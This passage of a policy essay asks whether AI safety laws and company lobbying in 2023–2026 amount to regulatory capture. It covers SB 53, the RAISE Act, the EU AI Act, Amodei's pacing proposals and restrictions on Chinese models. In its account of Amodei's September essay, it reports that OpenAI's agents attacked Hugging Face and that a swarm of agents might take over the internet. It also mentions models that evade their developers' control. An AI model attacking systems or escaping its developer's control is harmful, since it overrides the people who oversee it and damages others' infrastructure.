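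The companies best able to afford SB 1047 therefore helped to defeat it, which is the opposite of what the capture account predicts. Many investors and start-up founders also opposed it, even though its spending threshold spared small developers. Meta might stop publishing its open-weight models if it risked a lawsuit over what strangers did with them, and the companies that built on those models would lose a free supplier. Newsom vetoed the bill partly because of the threshold, arguing that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones.

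Newsom then convened a group of experts, and their report shaped SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025. The new law kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but dropped the audits and the liability. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

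Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for requiring disclosure rather than pre-release approval, but has concerns about the law's definition of a frontier model. That definition can change, and California's technology department must review it by January 2027 and every year after, according to BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so the law created little extra work for it and slightly more for its rivals. A company seeking protection from competition would want that advantage, but a duty to publish documents is a very low barrier, and the revenue test exempts start-ups from most of it.

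New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology trade groups fought it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. It takes effect in 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's usual one, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most comparable rules. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version.

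### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act goes further than either state law. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to write technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine violators from August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

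Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from those on copyright and training data. They lose the exemption if they charge for the model or it has systemic risk. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the developer of a new model trained with that much computation would have the full duties even if anyone could download it. The exemption therefore helps a university or a small company far more than it helps developers whose open-weight models compete with the best closed ones.

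Large and small developers tried to lighten these rules. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on the underlying models, and Mistral, a French start-up that publishes many of its models, lobbied for the same. In 2025 the Commission issued a voluntary code that developers could follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law.

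| Rule | Position of large developers | Result | Who carries the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing (2023) | OpenAI proposed it; IBM opposed a new agency | No law | Developers above a capability level |
| SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic mildly favourable after amendments | Vetoed | Developers spending over $100 million on a model |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic backed it; OpenAI wanted other rules to count instead | In force | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations with revenue over $500 million |
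| RAISE Act (2025) | Trade groups opposed; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the rewritten version | Takes effect in 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | OpenAI lobbied to soften it; Meta refused the code | In force | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

### What companies lobbied and paid for

Most large developers fought binding rules or weakened them, then accepted what was left. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports similar concerns, based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like. The experts worried mainly that it would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. They worried less about costly rules that would protect the leading companies from competitors.

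The experts also described how companies gain influence. They mentioned agenda setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. These are informed opinions from a small group, and they don't show how often any of the methods worked. But agenda setting matters for both claims about public fear, because a company that decides which danger a hearing is about may not need to win the argument over the bill.

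Much of the lobbying has been about whether Congress or the states should make the rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in their place, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Technology trade groups had supported the moratorium, while Amodei campaigned against it. In its June 2026 framework, OpenAI proposed a compromise it called "reverse federalism". According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Congress would turn the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, which would then preempt (override) state laws.

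A single national rule should suit start-ups as well as large companies, since neither wants to deal with 50 different state laws. Preemption can also help companies that dislike regulation, because a weak federal law they are willing to accept can prevent states from passing stricter ones.

The companies and their executives also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set aside about $65 million for state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports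 candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Those sums were raised or promised early in the campaign, and final spending may differ. But Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. If companies mainly wanted rules to shut out competitors, we would expect more of the money to have gone to candidates who would pass such rules.

Anthropic is the exception among the large developers, which is why its motives have attracted the most suspicion. In August 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and favoured smaller competitors, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate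 economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, doesn't side completely with either man, but argues that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

### The call for a slowdown and the cartel charge

The dispute grew much larger in September. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for alarm: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

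The plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination for the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

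Sacks criticized that passage. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, and questioned whether METR, the evaluator Amodei had suggested, was independent of Anthropic.

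The antitrust complaint is serious. When competitors agree to limit how fast their products improve, customers lose something, whatever the competitors' motives. The leading companies might also benefit from slower development, because each could spend less on its next model without fear of falling behind. But a sincere safety agreement would look much the same from outside. A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, so even one that badly wanted to slow down would want its rivals bound too. A government that allowed such an agreement could reduce the risk to competition by limiting it to safety matters, publishing its terms and barring discussion of prices.

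Sacks dared the companies to slow down voluntarily to test whether they were seeking regulatory capture. Another possible motive, Berkowitz suggests, is that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

The companies have since partly passed Sacks's test. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic pushed back its release schedule, delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and began waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next. These steps slow the companies' own work, and a company that wanted only a legal barrier would have had little reason to take them before the barrier existed. But the steps are short, and the companies can end them whenever they like.

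Critics on the left and right agreed with Sacks about the evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that every part of the plan favoured Anthropic, which already did the kind of testing it wanted governments to require of others. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that the law requires banks to admit supervisors. He also argued that an evaluator who sits beside engineers earning several times as much will sooner or later apply for a job at the company. On the right, Erick Erickson complained in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability. He thought this suited Anthropic, because audits are a fixed cost while liability grows with what a product does. Erickson added that Anthropic's model, Claude, had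 written most of the column.

Europe will soon provide some evidence on the alternative Sacks prefers. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people will not need to prove negligence.

### Anthropic's leaked bill and the FRONTIER Act

In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The angriest critics said it was too weak.

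Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

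The draft would also have preempted state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced that bill on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It would preempt much the same state laws but is stricter about evaluators.

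Both bills rely on outside evaluators who would compete for business. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes the FRONTIER Act, expects competition to reward good work, though it also says that no developer would want an auditor known for being slow or expensive. To counter that pressure, the Act lets the Commerce Department revoke an evaluator's licence for biased or shoddy work. Anthropic's draft had no such licence and let evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act does, is much less likely to shut out a new developer than licensing developers would be, unless there are too few evaluators.

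Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had asked the company to translate its earlier proposals into a draft, and that the result did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. He also said that the wording on preemption was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

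Sacks attacked the same draft as too broad. It classed any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model, and he warned that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The two complaints could both be right, because a law can give a regulator very little power over the leading companies and still require hundreds of small ones to hire auditors. Such a law would suit an established company better than either a strict law or no law.

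### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and several of its positions differ sharply from those in the October draft. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

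*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh 2026) describes rules under which companies would have to assess a frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, without waiting for its release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. A speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To pace the frontier, an agency would compare a model's capabilities with its safeguards, and could stop a training run if the safeguards were inadequate, even without an imminent risk. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train.

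Under the plan, federal law would mostly set a minimum, and states could go further. Companies that complied could still be sued, which answers the objection that Amodei wanted regulation in place of liability. But Sacks's description of the approval process has become more accurate since September, because the plan now openly lets the government refuse approval.

OpenAI took a softer position on the same day. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each increase in capability. Parekh points out that they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement. Brockman was also a main backer of Leading the Future, which had campaigned against Bores, the kind of legislator who might turn such limits into law.

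Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", he wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (post quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). He also returned to the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which he put at about a hundredth of what leading models now take (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

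He has a point about that number. At the computing prices assumed in the earlier audit example, a model at the threshold would cost about $11 million to train and a leading model about $1.1 billion. A $2 million audit would add 18% to the first cost and 0.2% to the second. Many start-ups can raise $11 million. But a business that adapts an existing model for its own use normally spends a tiny fraction of that, so most small custom models would fall below the threshold unless the law also counted the computing used to train the original. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 would protect most of the rest.

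His charge is weaker on the plan's main provisions. A 60-day wait would first delay the company with the strongest model, and its competitors would use the time to catch up. An agency that could stop training runs could stop Anthropic's. A company that wanted protection from rivals would be unlikely to choose those rules, although it might accept them if it expected to influence the agency. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Lawmakers who took that worry seriously would be reluctant to grant the exemptions that make the plan easier on small developers.

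Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed nothing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the new proposals got a cool reception. By late November, legislators were also working with an updated FRONTIER Act and new proposals in California, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Transformer, 2026) discusses. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

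### Chinese open-weight models

The rule most likely to reduce access to AI models in the near future may be a restriction on Chinese models that has little to do with fear of extinction. Many American companies now build on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

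Sacks had opposed moves in this direction since the summer. Anthropic had accused several Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. Sacks said that treating Chinese models as tainted by unproven allegations of theft would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic did not want the competition (ChinaTechNews's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). He argued that once a model's weights are public, an American company can run and retrain it on its own machines without sending any data to China. He cited, among other examples, the coding tool Cursor, whose makers had started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The House chairs cited the same company as an example of the problem.

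Running a model domestically removes the risk that it sends data abroad, but the weights could still contain a hidden flaw that a buyer would have trouble finding. The recommendations are narrower than a ban, because Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the other companies named, could keep using the models for ordinary business. Contractors might still avoid the models altogether, because keeping separate ones for federal and other work is inconvenient. Developers of closed American models would then gain customers, as would anyone who publishes a good American open-weight model, so the second recommendation is important for competition as well as security.

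### Restrictions without a law

While legislators argued, AI companies began limiting access to some AI capabilities voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers with similar models could exploit them. OpenAI places fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work by security professionals who verify their identity.

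Anthropic also restricts customers' use of Claude Fable 5 for developing frontier AI, as EconoTimes notes. There is a safety argument for the restriction, because AI that helps build stronger AI is one of the two things that alarmed Amodei. The restriction also denies would-be competitors a tool that Anthropic's own researchers can use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary terms likewise forbid customers from using their systems' output to build competing models.

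The strongest models may not reach customers at all. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If the companies agree, only a few thousand people will be able to use those models. Jeremy Howard predicted that licensing would lead to a similar result, but this would happen without licensing.

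A voluntary restriction is easier to undo than a law, and it binds only the company that adopts it, so it stops mattering if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. It also gives outsiders fewer rights. A company refused a licence could ask for reasons and go to court, but a small security firm that Anthropic leaves off its list can do neither. The first partners for Mythos included some of the largest technology companies, among them Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all investors in Anthropic. There was a good reason to choose these companies, because their software runs on billions of devices, but smaller companies with less well-protected software had to wait.

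Safety may not be the only motive for limiting access to a model. The largest models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might limit access anyway. Outsiders can't easily tell why a company has done so, because they have to rely on its account of what the model can do. One of the stronger arguments for Amodei's plan is that evaluators with legal powers could check a company's claim that a model is too dangerous to release.

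### Which cases look like capture

Altman's 2023 licensing proposal fits the familiar story of a leading company inviting regulation that others would struggle to meet, but OpenAI's later actions do not. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits slightly, since the company already met most of the duties it backed. The best match is Anthropic's leaked bill of October 2026, which combined a low threshold, weak powers over the leading companies and a block on stricter state laws. Even there, the motive may have been fear of the government rather than of competitors. Hashim saw the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that the executive branch had targeted.

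SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and the European rules do not fit the claim that regulatory capture concentrates control of AI in a few companies. Large developers opposed or diluted all three, and the laws that were enacted put most of their burden on those developers. If capture means that an industry gets the regulation it wants, weaker rules are capture too, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed would recognise them as such. But weaker rules leave more companies free to build AI, so they can't explain why only a few control it.

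It is too early to judge the November plan, the FRONTIER Act or the proposals on Chinese models. For the first two, much depends on the threshold and on whether small companies are exempt. The most informative event would be the first time a regulator had grounds to stop a leading company's training run and had to decide whether to do so.
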